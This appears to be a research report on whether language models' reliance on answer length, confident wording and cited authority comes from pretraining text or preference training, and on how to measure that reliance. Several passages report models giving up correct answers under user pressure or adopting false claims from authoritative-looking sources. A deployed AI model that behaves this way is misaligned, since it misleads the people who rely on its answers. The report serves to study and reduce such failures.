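# Where language models' reliance on length, confidence and cited authority comes from: pretraining text or preference training

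## The three cues, the stages of training and the two explanations

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how text continues. Developers train these programs further to make assistants, which people use to answer questions, grade other models' answers and read documents for them. In all these jobs, models often treat a longer, more confident or better-sourced text as a better one, even when its content is no stronger. Researchers disagree about where this tendency comes from. It may come from the text that models learn to predict, if length, confidence and citations tend to accompany correct statements there. Or it may come from a later stage, in which developers reward the answers that human raters prefer, if raters like these features for their own sake. A developer who blames the wrong stage may spend much effort changing data that did not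 cause the problem.

Suppose someone asks an assistant a moral question: "I promised my grandmother I would keep her piano. She has died, I have no room for it, and a school nearby would use it. Is it wrong to give it away?" One reply says: "Probably not. I think she mainly wanted someone to look after it, and the school would." Another says: "No, it is certainly not wrong to give the piano away, and there is no room for serious doubt about this. What your grandmother wanted when she asked for that promise was, without question, for someone to look after the piano, and looking after the piano is exactly what the school would do. The ethicist Margaret Hollis has shown conclusively that giving it away in a case like yours is not wrong." (Hollis is an invented name.) Both replies reach the same verdict for the same reason. The longer one adds repetition, claims of certainty and a cited authority,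 none of which would help a reader who doubted that reason.

Length, expressed confidence and cited authority are surface cues, meaning features of a text that can change while its substance stays the same. Cue reliance is how much a model's judgment or answer changes when only the cue changes.

Length is the easiest cue to measure, but perhaps the hardest to change without changing anything else. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example pair of answers about the benefits of exercise. The short answer lists better cardiovascular health, stronger muscles and less stress. The padded answer is several times as long, but it also adds details about jogging, exercising for half an hour a day and cortisol. Someone who preferred the padded answer might be responding to its length or to the added details.

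Expressed confidence is how certain an answer's wording sounds, not the probability that the model assigns to the answer. A model may hedge an answer that it considers likely or flatly assert one that it considers unlikely. To test model judges, *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) pairs incorrect answers phrased as "definitively established" with correct answers phrased as merely possible, so that a judge relying on tone picks the wrong one. The paper's benchmark tests cited authority by adding fabricated citations, institutional references and scholarly jargon to incorrect answers.

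Relying on a cue can be reasonable. If Hollis existed and had studied promises to the dead, her opinion would be some evidence about the piano. Here, ecological validity, a term from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, means how well a cue predicts correctness in a given body of text. A reader who relies on a cue with high ecological validity does well on average, but goes wrong when someone adds the cue to an incorrect answer.

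### Writing, judging and yielding

A model can write long replies, prefer the longer of two replies when asked to compare them, and change its own answer after reading a long reply. People often treat these behaviours as one, but each needs its own evidence.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) prints two answers to the same question from the open model Tülu 3 70B, one from before preference training and one from after. They contain similar information, but the later answer is longer and has more structure and formatting.

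Judging matters because developers use models to rank other models, and use specially trained ones, called reward models, to score answers during training. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the reward models and model judges they tested chose the longer version of a reply about 60% of the time. That figure may not hold for current judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. This is roughly a tenth of the effects in studies from 2023, though the paper measured length in only one way. *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds that the bias varies by model family, so it needs to be measured for each judge.

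By contrast, several recent models still yield strongly as readers. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, took exam questions that Qwen3.5-27B almost never misses and added a note naming a wrong option. Attributing the note to a professor or the session's organiser, instead of another participant, raised the error rate by 10 to 27 percentage points with the rest of the note fixed. So did replacing "I think the answer is probably B, but I am not sure" with "The answer is B". Research agents, which search for documents and write reports from them, behave similarly. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found that these agents adopted false claims from high-authority sources 61.0% of the time and from low-authority sources 46.2% of the time. Presentation had a larger effect, as the agents adopted 61.0% of claims laid out as papers and 37.5% of those laid out as posts.

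The evidence on length is harder to interpret. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) finds that longer messages persuade language models more, but the experimenters lengthened the messages by allowing the model that wrote them more tokens (words or pieces of words). The longer messages may therefore also contain more arguments.

This report distinguishes two forms of yielding: deference, in which a model shifts its answer toward a claim stated in its prompt, and capitulation, in which it gives up an answer it has already stated when the user objects.

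Findings about the behaviour that is most convenient to study may not carry over to the others. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tried a similar inference in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, and it failed. They followed two small open model families through training, both as writers of short stories and as judges of story pairs. Training made the writing clearly more predictable. To a model from the other family, the trained models' stories were 7 to 9% less surprising per token in one case and 24 to 25% in the other. Yet when the same models judged which of two stories was better, their estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point. The data allow for a rise of about five points on the most contrasting pairs, so they rule out a shift as clear as the change in the writing, but not a small one.

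Predictability is not one of the three cues, but the same study also found that changing one word in the question could reverse the direction of an apparent length bias in one family of judges. When asked which story was "more creative", the OLMo-2 judges preferred longer stories, and this preference grew with training. When asked which was "better", they preferred shorter stories, and that preference also grew with training. The Zephyr judges preferred longer stories under both questions, increasingly so with training. The "better" results are more trustworthy, because the trained judges asked about creativity could no longer reliably tell a story from a scrambled version of its own words.

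Yielding to a cited source is partly separate from yielding to a user who claims expertise. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, compared a wrong answer credited to "the verified source" with the same wrong answer from a user claiming expertise. They then found and removed a pattern of internal activity associated with each cue. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the source pattern cut agreement with the wrong source by 69.6 points and agreement with the wrong user by only 16.8. Removing the user pattern cut agreement with the source by 10.8 points and with the user by 41.6. A model that has stopped agreeing with its users' mistakes may therefore still follow a bad citation.

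### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, most of it from the web. At each step the developer adjusts the model so that it gives more probability to the token that came next in the text. Nobody labels the statements as true or false, and the result is called a base model. In an example from Lambert, Llama 3.1 405B Base is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about governors, gambling law and plant breeders, as though finishing a web page.

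However, a "base" model may already have been trained on assistant-style text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model, describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining followed by 100 billion tokens of "midtraining". The developers chose data for the later stages to strengthen skills such as instruction following, and they still release the result as a base model.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still trains the model to predict the next token, but only on example prompts with good responses. The model learns to answer as an assistant, and it picks up the style of the examples along with their content.

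Preference training uses comparisons. Raters, human or automated, see two responses to one prompt and choose the better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first fits a reward model r to these choices, usually on the assumption that

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 1 gives about 0.73. The assistant then writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the assistant on the pairs themselves. Either way the lesson concerns whole responses and which is better, where SFT teaches one token at a time.

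Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces raters' preferences with a check that a program can run, such as whether a sum is right. No such check exists for the question about the piano. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), Mellum 2's developers chose RLVR because every prompt in their training set had an unambiguous check, so they needed no reward model. Such a check does not reward a confident tone or a famous name. Training with it may still lengthen a model's reasoning if longer reasoning reaches the right answer more often.

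Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at different stages of training. Comparing these checkpoints is one of the main ways to find out when a habit appeared.

### Where the reliance could come from

The pretraining explanation is that the cues are somewhat correlated with correctness in written text, and that a model learns this correlation by learning to predict text well. For example, encyclopaedias state things flatly and give sources, while guesses on forums are often short and hedged. If this pattern holds across the corpus, a base model should already rely on the cues before preference training, and most strongly on those that best predict correctness.

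According to the preference explanation, the model learned the habit from human preference judgments. Lambert suggests that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to users who evaluate them quickly. A reward model trained on these judgments may give higher scores for length itself, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to raise its score. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects published evidence for this explanation, including findings that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight length bias in preference data and that reward models favour overconfidence.

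A formula makes the relation between the two clearer, at least for writing. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, set out the standard result that reward training approximately multiplies a response's earlier probability by exp(β·r), where β sets how far the reward may pull the model from its starting point. For a long reply L and a short reply S to the same prompt, it follows that

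log-odds of L over S after = log-odds of L over S before + β(r(L) − r(S)).

The "before" term reflects the effects of pretraining and SFT, and the reward term reflects what preference training added. If the model was equally likely to write either reply before preference training, and β(r(L) − r(S)) equals 1, it will write the long reply about 2.7 times as often as the short one afterward. Both terms can be positive at once, so evidence for one explanation is not evidence against the other.

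The raters' preferences also do not fully determine the reward term. A reward model is a pretrained model with further training, and Christian and colleagues show that it keeps some of the pretrained model's biases. They compared reward models that the same developer had built with the same preference data, one from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers for the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model rated variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model rated variants of "Freedom" highest. Their study concerns values, so it does not establish whether reward models inherit a preference for length or certainty in the same way.

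SFT could also be the source. If the example responses are long, certain and full of references, a model trained to imitate them will write that way even without preference training. SFT also introduces the role of an assistant responding to a user, which may change how the model treats what the user tells it. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied a related behaviour. They gave models short moral accounts, supplied a verdict as the model's own, and had the user disagree. In the open model Apertus v1 8B, disagreement raised the rate of abandoned verdicts by 10 percentage points at the base checkpoint and by 27 after SFT, before any later training stage. But a rise at SFT could still originate in preference training, because developers often take example responses from another model. If that model had been through preference training, a model imitating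 its responses could learn its raters' preferences.

The remaining possibility is that pretraining creates a tendency and later stages strengthen it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) finds that most of the internal components involved in agreeing with a user are already present in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, and that post-training amplifies the ones that carry the user's stated opinion. This fits what Lambert calls the elicitation view, that post-training mostly draws out what a base model can already do. He thinks this view holds best for light post-training and less well for the heavy reinforcement learning used in frontier models.

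The four accounts lead to different expectations:

| Source of the reliance | Base model | Preference data | Later checkpoints | Remedy it recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Clear reliance, strongest for the cues with the highest ecological validity | No skew toward the cue needed | Little change | Change the pretraining text, or correct the finished model |
| Preference training | Little or no reliance | Raters favour the cue beyond what the content deserves | A rise during RLHF or DPO, growing with more optimisation | Rebalance the comparisons or correct the reward |
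| SFT | Little or no reliance | No skew needed | A jump at the SFT checkpoint | Rewrite or filter the example responses |
| Pretraining disposition, strengthened later | Weak but measurable reliance | A mild skew may be enough | The same cues matter, with larger effects | Change the strengthening stage, and expect some reliance to remain |

These expectations apply to one model, one cue and one behaviour at a time. Much of the dispute concerns sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) note in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that different studies have placed its origin at pretraining, instruction tuning or preference optimisation. They attribute part of the disagreement to studies measuring different things, since in their own models deference was present from the start while capitulation mostly arrived with post-training.

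The last column also needs care, because a remedy that works does not prove where the problem began. Training a reward model on pairs in which the padded answer loses could reduce its preference for padding whether that preference came from raters or from the web. The stronger test is to change one suspected cause, hold the rest of the training fixed, and see whether the reliance still develops.

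## Measuring how far a cue moves a model

To find out when a model began relying on a cue, researchers first need to measure how much it relies on that cue. A fair measurement needs pairs of texts that differ only in the cue. Comparing a reward model's average score for long answers with its average for short ones doesn't isolate the effect of length. People who write long answers may also know more or take more care, so even a reward model that ignored length would probably score their answers higher.

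### Building the pairs

A template is often enough to vary expressed confidence. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) phrased each correct and incorrect answer both as "The answer is X" and as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". They argue that a reward model that can tell right from wrong on a task should rank the correct, direct answer first, followed by correct and hedged, incorrect and hedged, and finally incorrect and direct. A preference for directness is therefore better evidence of reliance on tone when the answer is incorrect, since a model that prefers directness in a correct answer may be judging well.

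Cited authority is harder to isolate because a citation usually comes with a claim. Kumar and Chopra show each question without a source, with a source endorsing the correct answer, and with the same source endorsing a wrong answer in the same words. To separate the source's standing from its claim, they also keep the wrong answer fixed and change only the description of the source, from a hedged suggestion to a "verified source". In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) pair both true and false claims with both real and fabricated citations. In the seven models they tested, both kinds of citation raised hallucination rates compared with no citation.

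A test of one cue can easily change more than that cue. The authority pairs in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* mix jargon with citations, so a judge that chose the incorrect answers may have been responding to either. One judge, Gemma 4 26B A4B, picked the correct answer in only 51% of these pairs, but measuring how much the citations lowered its accuracy would require also testing it on the same pairs without the citations.

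Researchers usually ask a language model to lengthen answers, because no template can lengthen an arbitrary answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues told their model to make each response longer "but change *nothing* else". Models do not follow this instruction exactly. They also correct spelling, improve the grammar and make the tone more formal, and a reward model may respond to any of these changes.

### Rewriting twice

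Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrate the problem with a feature that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each one to start with a consonant. GPT-4o also fixed the typos. In one example the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if starting with a vowel had lowered it by two points.

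Their method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE), corrects for this by rewriting the text a second time. GPT-4o rewrote the corrected review to start with a vowel again, and the researchers compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both rewrites had clean spelling and scored −5.6, so the false effect disappeared.

For length, the procedure is as follows:

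1. Take an answer and label it long or short.
2. Ask a model to change it to the opposite length and alter nothing else.
3. Ask the model to change the result back to the original length, again altering nothing else.
4. Score both rewrites and subtract the short one's reward from the long one's.
5. Average this difference over many answers.

If y is a short answer and r is the reward, the estimate for that answer is

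δ = r(lengthen(y)) − r(shorten(lengthen(y))).

If y is a long answer, it is

δ = r(lengthen(shorten(y))) − r(shorten(y)).

One example from Reber and colleagues is a short, informal answer about video game controls. The original scored 0.117, the longer rewrite 0.155, and that rewrite shortened again 0.147. Comparing the original with the longer version suggests that length added 0.038, but comparing the two rewrites suggests it added only 0.007. Most of the gain remained after the shortening, so it probably came from the rewrites' tidier prose.

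The method assumes that rewriting errors don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward doesn't depend on the cue. Spelling corrections plausibly satisfy the first assumption, since the model makes them whether it is lengthening or shortening, but added content often violates it. Suppose a model lengthens the short reply about the grandmother's piano by adding that pianos deteriorate when nobody plays them, which is a new reason for giving the piano away. If the model adds a reason whenever it lengthens a text and drops one whenever it shortens one, every long version will have more reasons than its short counterpart, and a second rewrite will not cancel the difference. The padded answer about exercise has the same problem.

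The second rewrite can also introduce its own changes. Another printed example begins with the claim that aluminium foil "will definitely keep" things from heating up in the sun. The longer version keeps this wording, but the re-shortened version has "can keep". A pair meant to differ in length therefore also differs in expressed confidence.

For these reasons, someone has to read the pairs. A simple check is to list the claims in each version and discard the pair if the lists differ. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* reports a manual reading of 50 randomly chosen examples for each of its new cues. Reber and colleagues found that their rewriter sometimes answered a question it was supposed to rewrite. They also found texts for which the change made no sense. For example, the rewriter made a neutral question about folding clothes negative by changing it to ask whether they should be "frustratingly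 square".

It also helps to test both adding a cue and removing it. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an explainer model to predict which features raise a reward model's scores. They fully accept a prediction only if adding the feature to the lower-scoring response raises its reward and removing it from the higher-scoring response lowers its reward. For one reward model, 65% of their best explainer's predictions passed the addition test and 59% passed the removal test, but only 48% passed both.

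Mathematics allows a stricter design, because researchers can verify that both versions are correct. Fein and colleagues paired the same incorrect solution with a concise correct one, averaging 171 words, and with a verbose correct one, averaging 477. A reward model that ignores length should prefer each correct solution to the incorrect one equally often. Although both are correct, the verbose solution may still explain more.

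### Scoring judges and reward models

Given a set of pairs, the simplest statistic is skew, the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with the stronger cue. Write s⁺ᵢ for its score of that version in pair i and s⁻ᵢ for its score of the other. Then, following Bharadwaj and colleagues,

skew = (1/N) Σ 1[s⁺ᵢ > s⁻ᵢ],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Their second statistic is disagreement with the human majority,

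disagreement = (1/N) Σ |1[s⁺ᵢ > s⁻ᵢ] − hᵢ|,

where hᵢ is 1 if most human raters prefer the version with the stronger cue and 0 if they do not.

A judge can have the same skew as raters and still disagree with them. Suppose raters prefer the longer version in five pairs out of ten, and the judge prefers it only in the other five. Both have a skew of 50%, but they disagree on every pair.

Bharadwaj and colleagues treat the raters' own skew as the level a model should match. This is sensible if the aim is to predict human preferences, but a match cannot show that a model is free of cue reliance. If raters like padding for its own sake, a reward model that matches them perfectly will also score padded answers higher, as the preference explanation predicts.

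Human majorities can also be narrow. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three judgments for each of 100 length pairs and kept the 89 with a clear majority. They report an agreement rate of 71.9%, counting a unanimous pair as 1 and a two-to-one pair as two thirds, which implies that the raters were unanimous on about 14 of the 89 pairs (16%). Three people tossing coins would all agree 25% of the time, although these raters could also answer "Tie", which makes unanimity rarer. Some of a model's measured disagreement with humans on length must therefore come from noise in the human labels.

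Skew also does not measure the size of a preference. A reward difference of 0.01 counts as much as a difference of 2, though the larger one would have far more influence on a model trained with that reward. The average difference, which RATE estimates, is worth reporting alongside skew.

When a judge sees both responses at once, their order affects its choice. In *Judging the Judges*, the longer response came first in 34 of 50 length pairs, so a judge that always chose the first response would have appeared to prefer the longer one 68% of the time. Showing every pair in both orders removes this problem. The paper also measures position bias directly by showing judges two identical responses.

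### Firmness, push and flips

When a model answers a question after reading a cue, the cue's effect has to be measured differently, because the model would have an answer even without the cue. Yao and colleagues use multiple-choice questions so that they can read the model's probability for each option directly. They ask each question once alone and once with a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B".

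Let a be the model's answer to the question alone and x the option that the cue favours. Write p₀ for the model's probabilities before the cue and p₁ for those after it. Then

firmness = log p₀(a) − log p₀(x),

push = firmness − [log p₁(a) − log p₁(x)].

Firmness is how far the model's own answer leads the suggested one, in log-odds. Push is how much of that lead the cue removes. The flip rate is the share of initially correct answers that change to the suggested one.

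A flip requires a push at least as large as the lead. Rearranging the definition gives

lead after the cue = firmness − push.

For x to become the model's answer, it must be at least as probable as a after the cue, so the lead must be zero or negative, which requires push ≥ firmness. A push that large does not guarantee that x becomes the answer, because with three or more options a third may become more probable than both.

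Suppose a question has two options and a cue pushes the model away from its own answer by 2 in log-odds. If that answer starts with a lead of 1, the cue changes the lead to −1, the answer's probability falls from 73% to 27%, and the model switches answers. If the lead starts at 3, the cue reduces it to 1, the probability falls from 95% to 73%, and the model keeps its answer. The shift in log-odds is the same in both cases.

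A low flip rate can therefore mean that a model started with large leads, not that the cue had little influence on it. Suppose one model has leads of 1 on half its answers and 3 on the rest, while another has leads of 3 on all of them. A push of 2 flips half of the first model's answers and none of the second's, although the cue influences both equally. A stronger cue, with a push of 3.5, would flip every answer in both models.

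Leads vary enough in practice for this to matter. Yao and colleagues divided each model's initially correct answers into fifths by firmness. The push of "I think the answer is X" varied by at most a factor of two or three from the loosest fifth to the firmest, while the lead grew several-fold. They therefore compare models only on questions where the models' leads are similar, a control called matched firmness.

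This method needs access to a model's probabilities, and it reads only the first token of the answer. For closed models, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, estimate firmness by asking the same question repeatedly. If p̂ is the share of replies that give one of two verdicts, they compute

u = 1 − |2p̂ − 1|,

which is 0 when all the replies agree and 1 when they split evenly. On 240 moral questions, a user's opposing opinion raised the rate at which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict by 25.5 percentage points. On the ten questions where its own replies had been most divided, the rise was 91.7 points. It was still 17.5 points on questions where all 21 replies had agreed. But 21 matching replies do not prove certainty, since a model that gives the other verdict 13% of the time will still produce such a run about once in twenty attempts.

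The replies after the cue also need repeated sampling. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, draw 20 replies for each question and condition. If a model gives way to the cue in 20% of its replies, its most likely reply will still be to hold firm, and a test that uses only that reply will record no effect.

### Ruling out other causes

A sentence that favours option B also contains the letter B, which may be enough to make a model more likely to choose B. Yao and colleagues control for this with a bare mention, "One of the listed options is B", which names B without endorsing it. On one set of exam questions, the bare mention had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement that the answer was B. Without this control, a researcher could mistake an effect of repetition for deference to professors. Comparing "I think the answer might be B" with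 "I'm quite sure the answer is B" is a better way to isolate expressed confidence, since both sentences name the option.

Gupta and colleagues show that this kind of oversight can reverse a published finding. The creators of the SycEval benchmark had reported that models give way more when an objection comes before their answer than after it. But in the two weakest forms of objection, only the early version named an alternative answer. Gupta and colleagues added a late version that also named one. Across five combinations of model and task, naming an answer increased how often models followed the user by 14 to 50 points. When both objections named an answer, the late one had the larger effect in three of the five combinations.

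Even instructions about format can affect the measurement. When Gupta and colleagues moved the request for a one-letter answer out of the user's objection and into the original question, one small model gave in to the objection 19 points more often and another 8 points less often. The two requests were worded slightly differently, but the opposite shifts are a good reason to keep such instructions in the same place throughout.

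Tests of capitulation also need a neutral second turn, because models sometimes change their answers when nobody has objected, and without this control those changes would count as capitulation. Huang and Cai use the remark "I have been looking at this particular question again this evening". One early checkpoint of OLMo-3 7B abandoned its first verdict after this remark with an average probability of 0.46. Huang and Zhang instead delete the user's objection and leave every other character of the conversation unchanged.

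Researchers also need to balance the order of the answer options, since a model may favour the first option or a particular letter. Yao and colleagues rotate the options so that the correct answer appears under each letter equally often, and Huang and Cai average over both orders of their two verdicts. For yes-or-no questions, Huang and Zhang found that pressure can make models say "no" more often whatever the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted 26 points toward "no" after a user claimed to be certain. If researchers asked only "Was the action wrong?", this would look like movement toward "acceptable". Huang and Zhang therefore also ask whether the action was acceptable, and average the results.

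### Questions without an answer key

Flip rates are calculated from answers that the model initially got right, so they require an answer key, and the question about the piano has none. Huang and Cai avoid this need by supplying the model's first verdict themselves. They set it to "wrong" in one run of each conversation and "acceptable" in another. The model then gives a second verdict after the user states an opinion, objects or makes the neutral remark.

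Planting both verdicts matters because a model may favor one of them regardless of the user. A model that tends to answer "acceptable" will often abandon a planted "wrong", which looks like deference to the user, and keep a planted "acceptable", which looks like resistance. Averaging over both planted verdicts offsets much of this bias.

Suppose a model gives these probabilities of "wrong" as its second verdict (the numbers are invented):

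| Planted verdict | User says "wrong" | Neutral remark | User says "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Acceptable | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Write P(v, u) for the entry with planted verdict v and user opinion u, using W for "wrong" and A for "acceptable". Huang and Cai's measure of deference is

¼[P(W, W) + P(A, W) − P(W, A) − P(A, A)],

which here is ¼(0.95 + 0.60 − 0.45 − 0.10) = 0.25. Its maximum is 0.5, for a model that always repeats the user's opinion.

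Capitulation measures how much more likely the model is to abandon the verdict after an opposing opinion than after the neutral remark. The probability rises from 0.15 to 0.55 when "wrong" is planted and from 0.20 to 0.60 when "acceptable" is planted. Both increases are 0.40, so capitulation is 0.40.

A planted verdict is not quite the same as one a model reached itself, and the text planted with it affects whether the model keeps it. Huang and Zhang planted some verdicts alone and others with a rationale that the same model had written. With no pressure from the user, models kept the verdicts with rationales more reliably. An opposing opinion caused more flips, and a rationale reduced that increase by only 3 points on average. Filler of the same length, which claimed careful thought but gave no argument, provided much of the same protection. The length of an earlier answer may therefore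 affect whether a model keeps it, so researchers should plant the same text in every condition they compare.

Studies should also report the form of the pressure. Huang and Zhang found almost no correlation between how strongly models respond to an opposing opinion and how strongly they respond to an objection that offers no alternative. GPT-5 mini moved by 38 points under a fairly confident opinion and by 5 under a hedged objection, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 13 under the opinion and 22 under the objection.

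On moral questions, these measures cannot distinguish a model giving in from a model changing its mind for good reason. They can on arithmetic problems, because each change is either toward the truth or away from it. When users challenged Claude Sonnet 4.6 on arithmetic, it often redid the calculation, and it abandoned wrong answers far more often than correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing new work, and after an opposing opinion it gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones.

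## Checking whether length, confidence and citations go with correctness in written text

If cited claims are right more often than uncited ones, even a careful reader should give them more credence, though how much more is an open question. How well each cue tracks correctness in written text, its ecological validity, also bears on where a model's reliance comes from, because the pretraining explanation predicts that models rely most on the cues with the highest validity. Validity can be measured without a language model, by taking a body of text, finding out which claims in it are correct, and counting how often each cue accompanies them.

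Brunswik introduced ecological validity in the 1940s with perceptual cues in mind. A banana's colour, for example, is a good guide to its ripeness. A sticker is no guide if ripe and unripe bananas carry stickers equally often, but it would be an excellent cue in a shop that put stickers only on ripe fruit. Validity therefore depends on the surroundings as well as on the cue. A citation might likewise predict correctness in an encyclopaedia but not on websites that sell herbs.

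For a cue that is either present or absent, such as a citation, a researcher can draw a sample of texts about matters with known answers and have someone grade each text, ideally without seeing the cue. The researcher then compares how often the cue occurs in the correct texts and in the wrong ones. Statisticians call the ratio of these two rates the likelihood ratio:

LR = P(cue | correct) / P(cue | wrong).

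A ratio of 1 means the cue gives no information about correctness. Length comes in degrees, so a researcher can choose a cut-off, such as 2,000 words, or measure how often a randomly chosen correct text is longer than a randomly chosen wrong one. If length gave no information, the correct text would be longer half the time.

Researchers can also estimate how much each cue helps predict correctness when the other cues stay fixed. The result can differ from testing each cue alone, because the cues overlap. Long texts have more room for citations, so length could seem to predict correctness only because citations do.

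### How far a cue should move a reader

Suppose that 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong answers carry a citation (the figures are invented). The likelihood ratio is 1.5. By Bayes' rule,

log-odds of being correct, given the cue = log-odds before + ln LR,

so a citation justifies a shift of ln 1.5, or about 0.4. A reader who thought a claim 50% likely should now think it 60% likely, and one who thought it 80% likely should go to about 86%.

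A model that shifts its log-odds by 0.4 is giving the citation its proper weight, and any larger shift is over-reliance. A shift of 2, for example, would multiply the odds by about 7.4 when the evidence supports only 1.5. With two options, a citation of this quality should overturn only answers that the model had considered less than 60% likely, since those have a log-odds lead below 0.4.

A missing citation is also evidence. In the same example, 40% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones have no citation, which justifies a shift of 0.4 in the other direction. Both shifts are relative to the judgment of a reader who doesn't yet know whether the claim has a citation. An experiment that compares cited and uncited versions of a claim measures both shifts together, so only a gap larger than about 0.8 suggests over-reliance.

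A reader also can't just add up the shifts for several cues. If the long answers were exactly the ones with citations, each cue alone would justify a shift of 0.4, and the two together would still justify only 0.4.

Some tests, like those in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, are built from wrong answers with invented citations, so a citation in them is a sign of error. A judge that gave citations exactly the weight they deserve in ordinary text would still lose some accuracy on these tests. Failing one is good evidence that a judge relies on citations, but showing that it relies on them too much requires measuring how well citations track correctness in ordinary text.

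### Length, and the trouble with votes

The best-known measurement of how length relates to quality comes from Wikipedia, where volunteers give "featured" status to articles they judge well written, comprehensive and well researched. *Size matters* (Blumenstock, 2008) compared all the featured articles with 9,513 random articles. Classifying an article as featured if it had more than 2,000 words was correct 96.3% of the time.

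That figure overstates how well the rule works, because ordinary articles outnumbered featured ones by about six to one, and calling every article ordinary would have been right about 86% of the time. In *Identifying Featured Articles in Wikipedia*, Lipka and Stein (2010) tested length again on equal numbers of featured and ordinary articles, all with more than 800 words. Accuracy fell to 79% for biology and 89% for history. When they trained a word-count classifier on biology and applied it to history, it identified none of the featured articles with 1,500 to 2,500 words.

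Length is still a strong cue for featured status. Of the articles that their word-count classifiers labelled as featured within each subject, 76% in biology and 87% in history were, which implies likelihood ratios of about 3 and 7. But featured status is not the same as correctness. Reviewers look for comprehensive articles, so the label partly measures length itself, and an error-free two-paragraph article would not qualify. Blumenstock concluded only that long articles are featured and vice versa.

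Researchers usually measure quality on question-and-answer sites by votes. In *Understanding Usefulness in Developer Explanations on Stack Overflow*, Obaidi, Qengaj and colleagues (2026) analysed 59,398 answers to 3,323 popular questions on the programming site. They calculated each answer's share of the total score for all answers to the same question. This share had a rank correlation of 0.19 with the number of words, 0.23 with the number of links and 0.41 with the author's reputation on the site. Its strongest correlation, −0.50, was with the time the author took to reply.

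These would be useful estimates of validity if votes tracked correctness, but Obaidi and colleagues warn that votes do not measure correctness directly. Early answers have more time to collect votes, and more people see them. Reputation is especially hard to test this way because authors earn it from votes.

Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016), in *The Myopia of Crowds*, found further reasons for doubt in data from 250 communities on the Stack Exchange network, which includes Stack Overflow. An answer's position on the page and its share of all the words written in reply to the question were the two best predictors of whether a user would choose it. Both mattered more as the number of answers grew, as one would expect if users were skimming. Once the statistical model included these two features, reputation and links made little difference, and the answer's word count had a slightly negative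 weight.

People were also more likely to vote for an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, although acceptance does not improve an answer. The two common labels for quality, an answer's score and its acceptance, had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2. *Features that Predict the Acceptability of Java and JavaScript Answers* (2021) likewise reports that votes did not influence which answers askers accepted. Acceptance is also a flawed label, since Burghardt and colleagues found that askers relied on page position and word share even more than voters did.

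Using votes to show that longer answers are more likely to be correct is therefore close to circular. If website users vote for longer answers because they are longer, as the preference explanation says paid raters do, length will predict votes even where it has nothing to do with correctness.

Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, checked Java security code in Stack Overflow answers against published criteria. For example, code that accepts any security certificate is insecure. They labelled 785 answers secure and 644 insecure. The insecure answers had a higher average score (14 against 5), but a rank-based test found no difference (p = 0.97), so a few very popular insecure answers probably account for the gap. Askers accepted 38% of the secure answers and 37% of the insecure ones. One likely reason they accepted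 insecure answers about as often is that switching off a security check often makes an error message go away, which is what the asker wanted.

The relation between length and correctness can even be negative when models write the answers. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) examines ten sampled responses to each question and finds that longer responses were generally correct less often, particularly on the MATH set of mathematics problems. Harder questions may lead models to write more and make more mistakes, so the finding does not show that extra length causes errors. It does rule out treating length as a sign of correctness in every kind of text.

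### Citations and authority

Health websites allow a more direct test because they can be checked against medical reference works. *Indicators of accuracy of consumer health information on the Internet* (Fallis and Frické, 2002) graded 100 web pages about treating fever in children against a checklist drawn from authoritative sources. Accuracy correlated with having an organisation's web domain, a copyright notice and the logo of HONcode, a code of conduct for health sites. It did not correlate with naming the author or with the author's medical credentials, although published guides recommended looking for both.

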